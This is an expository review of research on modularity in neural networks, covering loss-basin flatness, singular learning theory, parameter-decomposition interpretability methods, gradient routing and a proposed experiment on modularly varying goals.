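The derivative with respect to *w*₂ is the hidden unit's activity, a feature in the usual sense. When the unit is on, the derivative with respect to *w*₁ is *w*₂*x*, which isn't the activity of any unit, and its size depends on a weight in the next layer.

Bushnaq replied that the team meant "feature" in the usual sense. For tiny parameter changes, the gradient describes a deep network as if it were one large linear layer, and features from earlier layers appear in it after passing through the later ones. Bushnaq accepted that this description couldn't be right more generally and called the result a "suggestive hint". The team planned to look for orthogonal features one layer at a time instead, an idea they later developed into an interpretability method.

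Becker-Kahn also questioned the assumptions about the loss, because the post had treated the output as a single number without explanation. With several outputs, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix between the gradients, so *H* is no longer a simple sum of their products. Bushnaq asked whether any loss used in practice mixes the outputs in this way, and Becker-Kahn conceded that the point mattered less than it had first seemed.

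The concession may have been too generous. The standard classification loss does mix a network's raw outputs, as Hebbar noted in the other discussion, but treating the final probabilities as the outputs removes this problem. A larger difficulty is that a classifier with definite labels can always lower this loss by becoming more confident, so no finite set of weights reaches the perfect solution that the derivation starts from. Hebbar acknowledged setting classification aside. In a footnote, CallumMcDougall and colleagues wrote that they were unsure what happens when the fit is imperfect, which was why they had proposed their experiment with noisy data.

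The most damaging objection was that the argument uses no significant fact about neural networks and requires only that *f* be smooth. Both models in the worked example are ordinary linear regressions, and statisticians have long known the flat direction in the second as collinearity. Becker-Kahn expected an argument of this kind to produce only simple facts that hold for almost any smooth function. A significant result would probably have to use something specific, such as random initialisation, gradient descent or the structure of the layers.

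Becker-Kahn made much the same criticism of Hebbar's post, saying that its "key result" was a standard theorem of differential geometry and that "information loss" came close to restating the linear dependence it was supposed to explain. Hebbar answered that the mathematics was only groundwork and that the real claim concerned ReLU networks. But in a later reply to the September note, Hebbar judged that the post had not held up well and might have been published too soon. Hebbar no longer believed the precise claim was relevant to practical networks, and thought an approximate version might be salvageable but doubted its value.

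Neither post supplied the difficult step, which was to get from modules to output gradients. A general fact about smooth functions can still be a useful step in a proof, but this derivation would apply unchanged to a network with no modules.

### Whether training finds flat minima

The argument for the second link is that a broad basin takes up more of parameter space, so training that starts at a random point is more likely to end there.

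Hebbar tested a version of this on networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples. The number of free directions at a solution did not seem to predict which solution training found. In further experiments on very small datasets, networks with more spare parameters were less likely to end at a solution with extra flat directions. Hebbar guessed that basins that were less flat had become more available.

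The guess points to a gap in the argument, which compares the sizes of basins but not their number. If one flat basin is 100 times as large as each of 10,000 sharp ones, a random starting point falls in the flat basin about 1 per cent of the time. Hebbar later said the number of solution sets was the most important thing the post had neglected.

Other experiments from the same circle were just as small. *Broad Basins and Data Compression* describes a nine-parameter network trained on the four examples of XOR, a task in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Plots showed that the loss was much flatter along the directions with the lowest eigenvalues, as the theory predicts. This tests the geometry around a solution, but not whether training tends to find flat solutions.

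Researchers outside these projects haven't settled the matter either. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on Hebbar's post, knew of some evidence that training favours flat basins but did not find it conclusive. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) revisits the related idea that solutions which work well on new data occupy far more of parameter space than solutions which don't, so training is more likely to land on them. It describes the recent experiments as seemingly contradictory. It reports that in one set, researchers drew weights at random until a network made no training errors, and the resulting networks did poorly on new data. If large regions alone explained good performance, random drawing should have found good networks too.

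### The same function with a different flatness

Both links faced an older objection. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that a ReLU network's flatness can change while the function it computes stays the same. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number multiplies its activity by that number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number cancels the change.

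Suppose the two-weight network has to output 0, 0 and 1 for the inputs −1, 0 and 1. Any positive weights with *w*₁*w*₂ = 1 solve the task. Only the input 1 contributes to the Hessian, whose eigenvalues are 0 and *w*₁² + *w*₂².

| *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Output for a positive input *x* | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | *x* | 0 and 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | *x* | 0 and 100.01 |

The second version has about 50 times the curvature, but the two networks give the same output on every input. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the highest curvature of any such minimum arbitrarily large, provided the curvature isn't zero to begin with. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many directions sharp at once.

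Measuring volume instead of curvature doesn't solve the problem, because the solutions here form an infinitely long curve and the strip of nearly correct weights around it has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues proved that the volume is also infinite around every minimum in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero, so by this measure all such minima are equally flat.

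A claim that modular networks are flatter is therefore incomplete. A modular network can be rescaled until it is sharper than a given tangled one, without changing what any of its units detects. The comparison needs a rule for choosing among the rescaled versions. Training provides one, since it starts from particular random weights and often includes a penalty on large ones. In the example, a penalty on squared weights would favour (1, 1) over (10, 0.1). Hebbar had mentioned in a footnote that the volume could be weighted by how likely the initial weights are, or a penalty could be added. With either remedy, the conjecture is about flatness under a given initialisation or penalty, and it has to specify which.

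Part of the August result still holds despite the objection. The size of the nonzero eigenvalues depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale, but rescaling doesn't change how many there are, and both rows of the table have exactly one. Rescaling therefore can't change the number of independent features in a solution.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a more careful way to measure flatness. It deals with models whose best solutions have flat directions, as those of neural networks usually do. The ordinary formula for a basin's volume fails for these models because it divides by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, which is zero if any direction is flat. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the volume of the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches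 zero. The theory uses the exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient (unrelated to the eigenvalues above), to measure flatness, and a lower value means a flatter minimum.

Three minima with a single parameter *w* show how it differs from curvature:

| Loss | Curvature at the minimum | Width where the loss is below 0.0001 | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
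| 100*w*² | 200 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| *w*⁴ | 0 | 0.2 | 1/4 |

The first two differ only in the scale of *w* and have the same coefficient. The third has no curvature at its minimum, but its loss still rises away from that point, and the coefficient reflects this. In the two-weight network, the coefficient is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, describe the coefficient as a new notion of flatness, because no smooth, reversible change of coordinates alters it. They also proved that

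rank H ≤ 2λ

where the rank of *H* is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. In the August result, that is the number of independent features. The team had therefore been counting something related to the coefficient, but the count can miss part of it. For the loss *w*⁴ the rank is 0 and 2λ is 1/2. The theorem also has conditions that limit its use here. It concerns the expected error on new data, not the training loss, and it assumes that the loss is analytic, a strong form of smoothness that ReLU networks generally lack.

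The theory also gives a precise version of the second link for Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting instead of picking one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes how competing basins share this probability. If two basins fit the data equally well, the one with the lower coefficient eventually has more of the probability as the number of examples *n* grows. The odds in its favour grow roughly as *n* raised to the difference between the coefficients. With invented coefficients of 5 and 10, going from 100 to 1,000 examples multiplies the odds by about 100,000. A better fit can outweigh this advantage, because the effect of fit on the odds grows exponentially with *n*.

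Gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, so this doesn't prove that ordinary training favors such basins. Someone would also still have to establish the first link by showing that modular solutions have lower learning coefficients than tangled solutions that fit the data equally well.

Researchers now have better tools for a test on real networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) developed a method for estimating how much of the parameter space around a trained network gives similar behaviour, described in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They can weight the space by a bell curve to keep the volume finite. They found that an earlier, faster estimator often gives only a lower bound, and improved it with gradient information that common training algorithms already provide. Their method could supply the figures missing from the 2022 posts if it were applied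 to modular and tangled retina networks with the same answers and the same number of working connections.

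## From modules to other units of analysis

Researchers who keep getting unclear answers can measure the same thing better, divide the system into different pieces, or ask a different question. After the camp project, members of the 2022 team looked for better axes for finding modules. Later they switched from grouping neurons to decomposing the weights. Other researchers trained networks to have modules instead of asking whether modules arise by themselves.

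### New axes for the old search

By 2024 Bushnaq was working on interpretability at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) presented a new way to describe a network's activity. Avery Griffin helped build and test early versions of the method, and the project adapted a display tool by Callum McDougall. The paper gives no reason for leaving the search for selection theorems. But the method does end with a search for modules that uses the Q score, and a companion theory paper returned to the link between modularity and flat directions in the loss.

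The method starts from the idea that much of what happens inside a network doesn't affect its output. If researchers remove what doesn't matter and choose better axes, they may find separate parts that they couldn't see by looking at individual neurons.

The change of axes has two steps. The first is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. The researcher drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. The second step works backwards from the output. For every input in a sample, the researcher calculates how strongly each direction in a layer affects each feature already chosen in the next layer. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent channels, then gives the layer's new axes. Directions that don't affect the next layer drop out, and the others are scaled by the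 size of their effect.

Suppose a layer carries two unrelated signals, *a* and *b*, that vary equally, and the output layer computes 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*. Each signal affects each output, so there are four connections. PCA of the outputs gives their sum and their difference as the new features:

(2a + b) + (a + 2b) = 3(a + b)

(2a + b) − (a + 2b) = a − b

The second step picks *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* as the axes of the earlier layer. Each affects only one output feature, which leaves two connections instead of four. PCA of the earlier layer could not have found these axes, because *a* and *b* vary equally and PCA ignores what later layers do with them. In a nonlinear network, the best axes can differ from one input to the next. Bushnaq and colleagues used a single set of axes as a compromise across all inputs, and had no proof that this always gives the fewest connections.

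They compared the new axes with PCA alone on four kinds of network. To measure how sparsely the features interact, they removed the weakest connections until performance fell below a set level, then counted the remaining ones.

The first task was modular addition, in which a small transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. Networks usually solve it by turning the numbers into waves of several frequencies, so each frequency would be a natural module. Across five trained networks, the middle layer had about 14 features with no apparent use under PCA and 3 under the new method. The new axes needed fewer connections than PCA's across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the other main layer in only three. They didn't separate the frequencies better, although 74 of the 150 most important features consisted almost entirely of one frequency,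 compared with 68 for PCA, because that difference came entirely from one network. The modules mostly matched the frequencies in a hand-picked network with a tuned setting, but not reliably in the others.

Results were better on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where the researchers tested five small networks that each classified about 47 per cent of the images correctly. The new axes needed fewer connections in every layer of every network. In the network shown in detail, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of its original value. The method also found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did, scoring 0.932 against 0.946, where 0.5 is chance. PCA spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers set the value along the single direction to its average for the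 correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This shows that the network uses the direction, though some improvement was likely because the researchers were supplying part of the answer.

The advantage largely disappeared in language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections under either set of axes before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new axes did only slightly better. The first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning, and PCA gave much the same result. TinyStories-1M, a far smaller model trained on children's stories, had consistently sparser connections under the new axes, but neither model showed evidence of modules.

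### What the small networks could not test

Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method was promising on toy models but had not achieved its goal on language models. They particularly suspected the method's assumption that a layer has at most one feature per dimension of its activity. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time, which is called superposition. They had known this was possible but started with a theory that left it out, because that theory was simpler and because they wanted to make a different bet from other researchers.

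The two toy tasks could not test that assumption. A network that does modular addition needs at most two features for each frequency, so even ten frequencies would fit easily into its 128 dimensions. The image networks probably relied on a few simple cues, such as hue and brightness. The method would have worked equally well on both tasks whether or not language models use superposition, so its success was a useful positive control but gave no evidence about the assumption that later seemed to fail.

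The kind of task probably contributed more to the gap than network size did. TinyStories-1M has only about four times as many parameters as the modular addition network, but even simple stories involve many more things to represent than there are frequencies in modular addition. A small network could have exposed the problem. In 2022, other researchers had published a toy model of superposition that stores five features in two dimensions, and a method limited to one feature per dimension can't recover all five.

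Superposition is still only the suspected cause. The GPT-2 analysis also used much less data for the second step, 500 passages compared with 50,000 for TinyStories-1M. Bushnaq and colleagues decided not to rerun it with more data because they reasoned that the method would still be too weak for their purposes even if the share of removable connections rose from about 80 to 90 per cent.

### Taking apart the weights

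The researchers had so far described a network's activity and grouped the neurons or directions in it. In the next project, *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) divided the weights instead. They looked for components that add up to the original weights, each with a value for every weight in the network. A component can use small parts of many neurons across several layers, and two components can share a neuron.

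They changed approach to clear up confusions in the usual one and to use clearer concepts to build a method that would work on real models. The usual approach trains a large dictionary of directions so that a few of them reproduce the model's activations on any input. But a larger dictionary tends to split each feature into narrower ones, so the number of features depends on the dictionary's size. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, either. Components of the weights have to add up to the model's original weights, which limits this splitting.

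Bushnaq gives another reason, using an imaginary language model that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, while others respond to anything furry. Axes based on animals make the furriness circuits look very complicated, and axes based on attributes make the elephant circuits look that way. No choice of axes for the activity suits both, but each circuit's weights show which directions it reads.

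Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method of January 2025, minimises three quantities at once:

- the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components
- the error in the network's output when it runs on only the few components that seem to matter most for an input
- the complexity of each component, measured by how many independent directions it uses and across how many layers.

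Braun and colleagues tested it on toy models in which they thought they knew the right answer. One was the toy model of superposition from 2022, which squeezes its inputs through a narrow layer and reconstructs them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of *W* belongs to one input feature. If only the third feature is active, the network needs only the third column, so the correct components are the separate columns. With five features and two dimensions, standard ways of splitting a matrix could find at most two components. The new method found all five, and their average cosine similarity to the true columns was 0.998, but they were about 11 per cent too short. The other toy models had to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, in one layer or across two.

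The method was too expensive and delicate for anything larger. Every component took as much memory as the network, and someone had to guess in advance how many components an input should use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both problems in June. They split each weight matrix into parts of the form *uv*ᵀ, which read one direction of the input and write to one direction of the output. For a matrix of 50 by 1,000 weights, this cuts the size of a part from 50,000 numbers to 1,050. A small extra network predicts how important each part is for an input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number

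m = g + (1 − g)r

where *g* is the predicted importance and *r* is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. An essential part has *g* = 1 and stays as it is, while a part with *g* = 0 can end up at any strength from nothing to full. Training penalises changes in the network's output and also penalises high values of *g*, so a part should get a high value only if the network needs it.

Random strengths make this test stricter than removing all the supposedly idle parts at once. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would seem idle. At random strengths they no longer cancel, and the average error is about 1.7.

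The new method matched the columns of the superposition model with a similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1 per cent. It also worked on a version with an extra layer and on a network spread over three layers, both cases where the earlier method had struggled or failed. Its results on the multi-layer networks still depended on the random starting point.

### Known answers that changed

The toy model with 100 functions and 50 neurons shows that a "known" answer can be uncertain. Braun and colleagues reported that its output weights split into about 100 components, one for each function. The stochastic method instead found a single large component that the network used for almost every input. Bushnaq and colleagues thought the newer result was right and attributed the older one to a badly chosen setting, but they acknowledged that they had originally been unsure which answer to expect.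 For those weights, the toy model had compared the two methods with each other more than it had tested them against the truth.

The network had seemed to beat the obvious strategy of giving each of 50 functions its own neuron and ignoring the other 50. Other researchers then found that this advantage came from a slight mixing of the target answers, caused by the network's fixed random input directions. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. The decompositions still matched the network's actual weights, but they were no longer evidence that the methods could find functions sharing neurons in the intended way.

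Bushnaq suggested fixing the toy model with a different measure of error. Training on the fourth power of the errors instead of their squares produced a network that handled all 100 functions about equally well. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served several functions. Researchers can now test the methods again on a network they understand better.

### A language model in 10,000 parts

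*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method to small transformers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the 2022 team's line of work to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the embeddings, which are the tables that convert between words and vectors.

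The main change was to replace some of the random strengths with the most damaging ones an adversary could find. Say 100 supposedly idle parts affect the output, with 50 adding 0.1 each and 50 subtracting 0.1 each. At random strengths, their effects mostly cancel out and typically shift the output by about 0.3. An adversary can keep all the positive parts and remove all the negative ones, which shifts the output by 5.

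This strictness excludes a decomposition that would otherwise get a perfect score. For every training example, someone could invent a component that gives the right output on that example and call it the only important one. This would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works. An adversary that can switch on other examples' components would quickly break it.

The decomposition produced 9,972 working parts, of which the model needed an average of 205, or 2.1 per cent, for each word or word fragment. The researchers could describe what many of the parts did, and some worked across several attention heads, the units that transformers use to move information between words.

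How well these parts explain the model depends on the test. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random strengths, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 when only the parts above various importance thresholds were left on. These increases are larger than they look, because the original model had already reached such losses after 8 to 27 per cent of its training. The decomposition also broke down when an adversary searched for failures. The divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can always exploit small amounts of noise in idle parts, but they wanted much more robustness than they had.

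They also tried to edit the model by changing one part so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same job with fewer side effects. They described the example as cherry-picked and the investigation as very preliminary. In their forum post about the work, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they were more confident and called the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale on models people care about. The decomposed model is still smaller than the GPT-2 model on which the 2024 method failed.

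The 2022 team asked whether training produces modularity, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network uses different parts on different inputs, because otherwise nobody could decompose it. This assumption is testable, since the method would have failed if every input had needed most of the parts. The low average of 205 parts supports it, though those parts don't reproduce all of the model's ability. But this is functional modularity of a particular kind, and the result doesn't show which training conditions cause it.

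A reader of the forum post worried that the most important circuits, such as those behind deception, might be active too often for a method that looks for rarely used parts. The reply cited two parts that help the model attend to the previous word and are used almost everywhere. The method can find such parts, but it would have trouble separating two circuits that are both active on every word of every text. This limit matters for anyone hoping to isolate an AI system's goals, because a goal might influence nearly everything the system does.

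Researchers also faced the old problem of grouping, since a mechanism may consist of many simple parts and they had to decide which ones belong together. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, registered a prediction that grouping parts by their effects on the output would recover the known mechanisms better than grouping parts that are important on the same inputs. The prediction was wrong. Lange and colleagues had faced a similar choice between grouping neurons by shared causes and by shared effects. The new unit of analysis still needed a measure of similarity, but Mayner could compare the groups with mechanisms from earlier work.

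### Building the modules in

Someone who only wants a modular network doesn't need to know when modules arise without help. The 2021 camp team had tried to reward networks for forming groups, and in 2025 Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues did something similar in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*. They wanted networks with clusters that a researcher could study one at a time. They fixed the clusters and added a term to the loss that rewards keeping the weights inside them:

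C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

With four equal clusters, evenly spread weights give *C* = 0.25 and complete separation gives 1. Ordinary trained networks had heavily entangled clusters. Networks trained with the extra term had more separate clusters, and these learned different and smaller circuits. The circuits are a more important result than the high *C*, because the training rewards a high *C* directly. Béna and Goodman's experiments also suggest that a high *C* doesn't guarantee separate functions.

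Gradient routing goes further by letting the researcher choose what each part of a network will learn. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced it in 2024 because ordinary training supervises only a network's outputs, not the mechanisms that produce them. During training, they block some updates according to the type of example. Examples about viruses, for instance, might update only one chosen region of the network. Deleting that region later should remove most of what the network learned about viruses. The method often worked even when they labelled only some of the relevant data, apparently because related knowledge tends to collect in a region that already handles the topic.

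In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested an improved version on a model trained on English Wikipedia, aiming to remove knowledge of biology. When some labels were wrong, it balanced removing biology against keeping other knowledge better than filtering the training data did. Retraining also took seven times as many steps to undo the removal as it did after a standard method that removes knowledge from a finished model.

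This comes closer than anything the 2022 team built to their hope of finding the part of a system that holds its goal and freezing it. It needs no theorem about selection, because the researcher decides where the function goes. But someone has to recognise the relevant examples during training, at least roughly. That is feasible for biology articles but much harder for a goal the system picks up without anyone intending it, which is the case that worried the team most.

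## Conjectures with exact conditions, and how to test one

The 2022 team hoped for a statement of when training must produce modules. Two groups have proved statements of roughly that kind for networks simple enough to analyse completely. Both results specify when modules should and should not appear, so an experiment could contradict them.

### When the cheapest code is modular

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, asked why some neurons encode a single variable while others respond to a mixture. They analysed a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its inputs in the activity of hidden units and then reconstructs the inputs from that activity. The inputs are a few numbers *s*, called sources, and the hidden activity is *z*:

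z = W_in s + b_in,  s = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0

The reconstruction has to be perfect, and activity can't be negative, because a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. Among all the networks that meet these conditions, the theory picks out the one that uses the least energy:

average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

A network counts as modular if each hidden unit depends on at most one source. Earlier work had shown that statistically independent sources get separate units. Dorrell and colleagues found a necessary and sufficient condition for modularity that applies to any finite dataset. The condition depends mostly on which combinations of extreme values occur in the data, and much less on how often they occur.

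Two sources are enough to see why. Each unit needs a bias just large enough to keep its activity from going below zero, and a large bias costs energy on every input. Suppose both sources have an average of zero and a lowest value of −1. Separate units would carry *s*₁ + 1 and *s*₂ + 1. Mixed units would carry (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2, each with its own bias. The weights cost the same in both designs, so only the activity matters:

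| Data | Energy with separate units | Energy with mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| The four corners (±1, ±1), equally common | 4 | 6 |
| The same corners, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) making up 90 per cent of the data | 4 | 6 |
| The points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), equally common | 3 | 2 |

In the second row, the sources have a correlation of 0.8, yet separate units are still more efficient. Both sources sometimes reach their lowest value together, so a unit that adds them needs a large bias, no matter how rarely that happens. In the third row, the sources are uncorrelated but never extreme at the same time. Mixing is more efficient there because a mixed unit needs only a smaller bias.

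For any number of sources, measured from their averages, the best network is modular if and only if every list of weights *w* satisfies

(min w·s)² + Σ w_j w_k ⟨s_j s_k⟩ > Σ (w_j min s_j)²

The minima run over the data, the middle sum runs over pairs of different sources, and the angle brackets mean an average. The formula assumes that each source's sign is chosen so that its minimum is no further from its average than its maximum is. If even one *w* violates the inequality, some units will mix sources. The constant λ doesn't appear in the inequality, so the answer doesn't depend on how heavily the energy measure counts the weights.

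The condition can also be drawn. For two uncorrelated sources, each with a lowest value of −1, the drawing shows the outline of the data and a circle of radius 1 centered on the average. The best network is modular if the outline encloses the circle, as the square in the first row does and the diamond in the third row doesn't. Correlation stretches the circle into an ellipse. Trimming the corners of a square dataset therefore leaves the best network modular until the cut reaches the circle or ellipse. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset at this limit, and removing one data point switched the best network from separate units to mixed ones. Across many other datasets, their inequalities correctly predicted which would give modular networks, while a standard measure of statistical dependence between the sources did not.

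The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear networks, so they drew three qualitative predictions from it. Cutting the corners off the data should cause mixing, and smaller cuts should cause less, until the network becomes modular. Removing similar amounts of data at random or from the centre should reduce modularity less. Adding correlations while keeping every extreme combination should leave modularity mostly intact.

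One test used images with a single lit pixel. The network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within the region. With ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden units separated the two answers when they were independent, but without those constraints they did not. Removing corners from the table of region and position combinations sharply reduced modularity. Other changes that made the answers just as informative about each other reduced it less, and removing the whole diagonal didn't cause units to mix the two answers. The effects ranked in the same order in a nonlinear autoencoder and a model trained on realistic images.

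A less obvious test used recurrent networks that had to produce two waves at once. If one wave has exactly twice the other's frequency, as with cos *t* and cos 2*t*, the faster wave is at its highest whenever the slower one is at its lowest, so a corner of the data is missing and the units should mix the two waves. If the frequency ratio is irrational, the waves eventually come close to every combination of values and should get separate units. Dorrell and colleagues proved both cases for linear networks, and trained networks behaved as predicted. Ratios such as 2:3 also gave separate units, but the team could prove this only in limited settings.

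They also used the theory to explain a puzzle about grid cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is at any of several places arranged in a hexagonal lattice. In one experiment, these cells kept encoding only position when the animals learned where rewards were. In another, the lattice warped towards the rewards. Rewards could appear anywhere in some sessions of the first experiment, but in the second they stayed in fixed places for the day, which made some combinations of position and reward impossible. In simulations, position and reward stayed in separate units until every room had fixed rewards. The explanation came after both experiments, though, so a new experiment that varied the reward positions would be better evidence.

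With these restrictions, a researcher can calculate a yes-or-no answer from the data before training anything. But the answer applies to the best possible network, which gradient descent might not find. In the nonlinear networks, the order of the effects carried over but the exact threshold did not. Requiring perfect reconstruction also gives one very rare data point as much influence as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, very rare points no longer affected the best network.

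The definition of modularity is also strict. It requires separate neurons for each source, and a researcher must know all the sources to apply it. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron encoded one object. To someone who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of those two.

### When modules fail to specialise

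In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) asked whether the parts of a network take on separate jobs when a designer has already divided it. They were interested in systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar things. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" can probably understand "brown cat".

They defined a family of datasets in which each example has *n* two-valued features, such as size, shape and colour, and every combination occurs once. Each example also has tags that identify it, like a serial number. The network has to output some of the features and another set of tags. It can work out an output feature from the input features or look it up from the input tags. Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but only the first would work for new combinations.

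With three features there are eight examples. A learner that uses the tags has to see all eight, while one that uses only the features needs three that are linearly independent. Three examples drawn at random meet that condition 57 per cent of the time, and four drawn at random include three that meet it 91 per cent of the time.

Jarvis and colleagues studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. Such a network, starting from small weights, learns a set of independent patterns called modes, and the strength of each follows a known curve:

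π(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) exp(−2λt/τ)]

Here λ measures how strongly the mode's input and output vary together, δ is the size of its input, π₀ is its starting strength and τ sets the speed of learning. The researchers calculated λ and δ for every dataset in the family, which let them predict the whole course of training. Simulations closely matched the predicted curves.

In an undivided network, the mode that connects input features to output features also involves the tags. The network can't learn the feature mapping without the tags, so it never becomes fully systematic on any dataset in the family. Dividing the hidden units by the outputs they produce helps only partly, because the units that produce features still receive the input tags. A part that receives any tags fails to specialise perfectly, so only a complete division works.

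"Never" is a strong word for an effect that can be very small. Their formulas imply that, after training on every combination, an undivided network takes a share

2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + kr²)

of each output feature from the input features and the rest from the tags, where *k* is the number of copies of the tags and *r* is their strength. With three features, three copies and a strength of 1, the share is 8/11, or 73 per cent. With ten features it is 99.7 per cent. The exact result holds in both cases, but few people would call the second network tangled.

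They tested the theory on a nonlinear network with images of three handwritten digits in a row. The network had to name each digit separately, which needs 30 output units, and also identify the whole number from 0 to 999, which needs 1,000. The theory predicted that in an undivided network, training to recognise whole numbers would interfere with the features that individual digits need. A split network, with half the filters and one kind of answer in each part, should avoid this. Over ten runs, the undivided network's error on individual digits could not settle until its error on whole numbers had come down. Only the split network's digit answers had near-zero error on both training and test images.

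This supports the prediction about interference between outputs. It doesn't test the stricter claim about inputs, because both parts of the split network received the whole image. The theory also doesn't explain how a network or its designer could find the right division.

Undivided networks develop modules in one result and stay tangled in the other. The two results are compatible because aligning variables with neurons has no benefit in a linear network with no limit on its activity. The hidden units in the single-pixel task also stayed mixed when Dorrell and colleagues removed their constraints. The contrast between softplus and tanh networks also fits this explanation, since only the units that couldn't go negative specialised.

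### A test of modularly varying goals

Neither theory covers goals that change during training, but an experiment could still refute the conjecture about them. The version to test is that gradient descent makes networks more modular when goals change but keep the same subtasks than when goals change equally often but share no subtasks.

The inputs could be two handwritten digits side by side. A goal is a set of five digits for the left side and another for the right, and the network should output yes if exactly one of the two digits is in its side's set. There are more than 30,000 such goals, so the same one would rarely come up twice. Each change of goal replaces the set on one side, but the network always has to recognise both digits.

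| Arm | Training |
|---|---|
| Fixed goal | The same two sets throughout |
| Modular variation | A new set for one side at each change |
| Non-modular variation | At each change, new yes-or-no labels from a random, untrained network that sees the whole image |
| Planted modules | As in modular variation, but starting from two separately trained halves |

All four arms would then switch to the same new pair of sets and train until their error on unseen images first falls to a preset level. Without this shared stopping point, one arm might look more modular only because it had learned the task less well. The researcher would report how many networks in each arm never reach that level. If many fail in one arm, the researcher would call the comparison inconclusive, because the networks that succeed may be unusual. The researcher would also use pilot runs to adjust the random labels until networks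 take about as long to learn them as to learn the digit rules.

Before the main runs, the researcher needs to check that modularity helps networks adapt in this task, because in the earlier digit-pair trial, tangled networks could adapt to a new goal as easily as modular ones. To do this, they would take planted networks and fixed-goal networks with equal accuracy, change the set on one side, and count the updates each needs to recover. If the planted networks aren't faster, modularity has no advantage in this task and the main experiment would be pointless. The theory assumes that advantage, so failing to find it in one reasonable task after another would be evidence against the theory.

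The measure has to be fixed in advance too, because different measures can give opposite answers about the same network. One suitable choice starts by showing the network every pairing of 100 left images with 100 right images. The variance of each unit's activity then divides into a part due to the left image (V_L), a part due to the right image (V_R) and a part due to the particular combination (V_C). The score for a hidden layer is

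M = Σ |V_L − V_R| / Σ (V_L + V_R + V_C)

with both sums over the units. *M* is 1 if every active unit responds to only one side. Adding a constant to a unit's activity doesn't change it, and dead units contribute nothing. The researcher would name the layer beforehand, since later layers have to combine the two sides.

Planted networks should score close to 1, and the score should fall as the researcher adds connections between the halves. Untrained networks give the score expected by chance. *M* would not detect parts that are separate only along directions that combine the activity of several neurons, so the result would apply only to separation by neurons.

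The number of runs depends on the smallest difference that matters, measured in standard deviations of the score between runs of the same arm. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the requirements are:

| Runs per arm | Smallest difference detected | Chance that a network from the higher arm outscores one from the lower arm |
|---|---|---|
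| 4 | about 2.4 standard deviations | 96 per cent |
| 17 | 1 standard deviation | 76 per cent |
| 64 | 0.5 standard deviations | 64 per cent |

With four runs per arm, about the number in the digit-pair trial, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference so large that the two arms' results hardly overlap.

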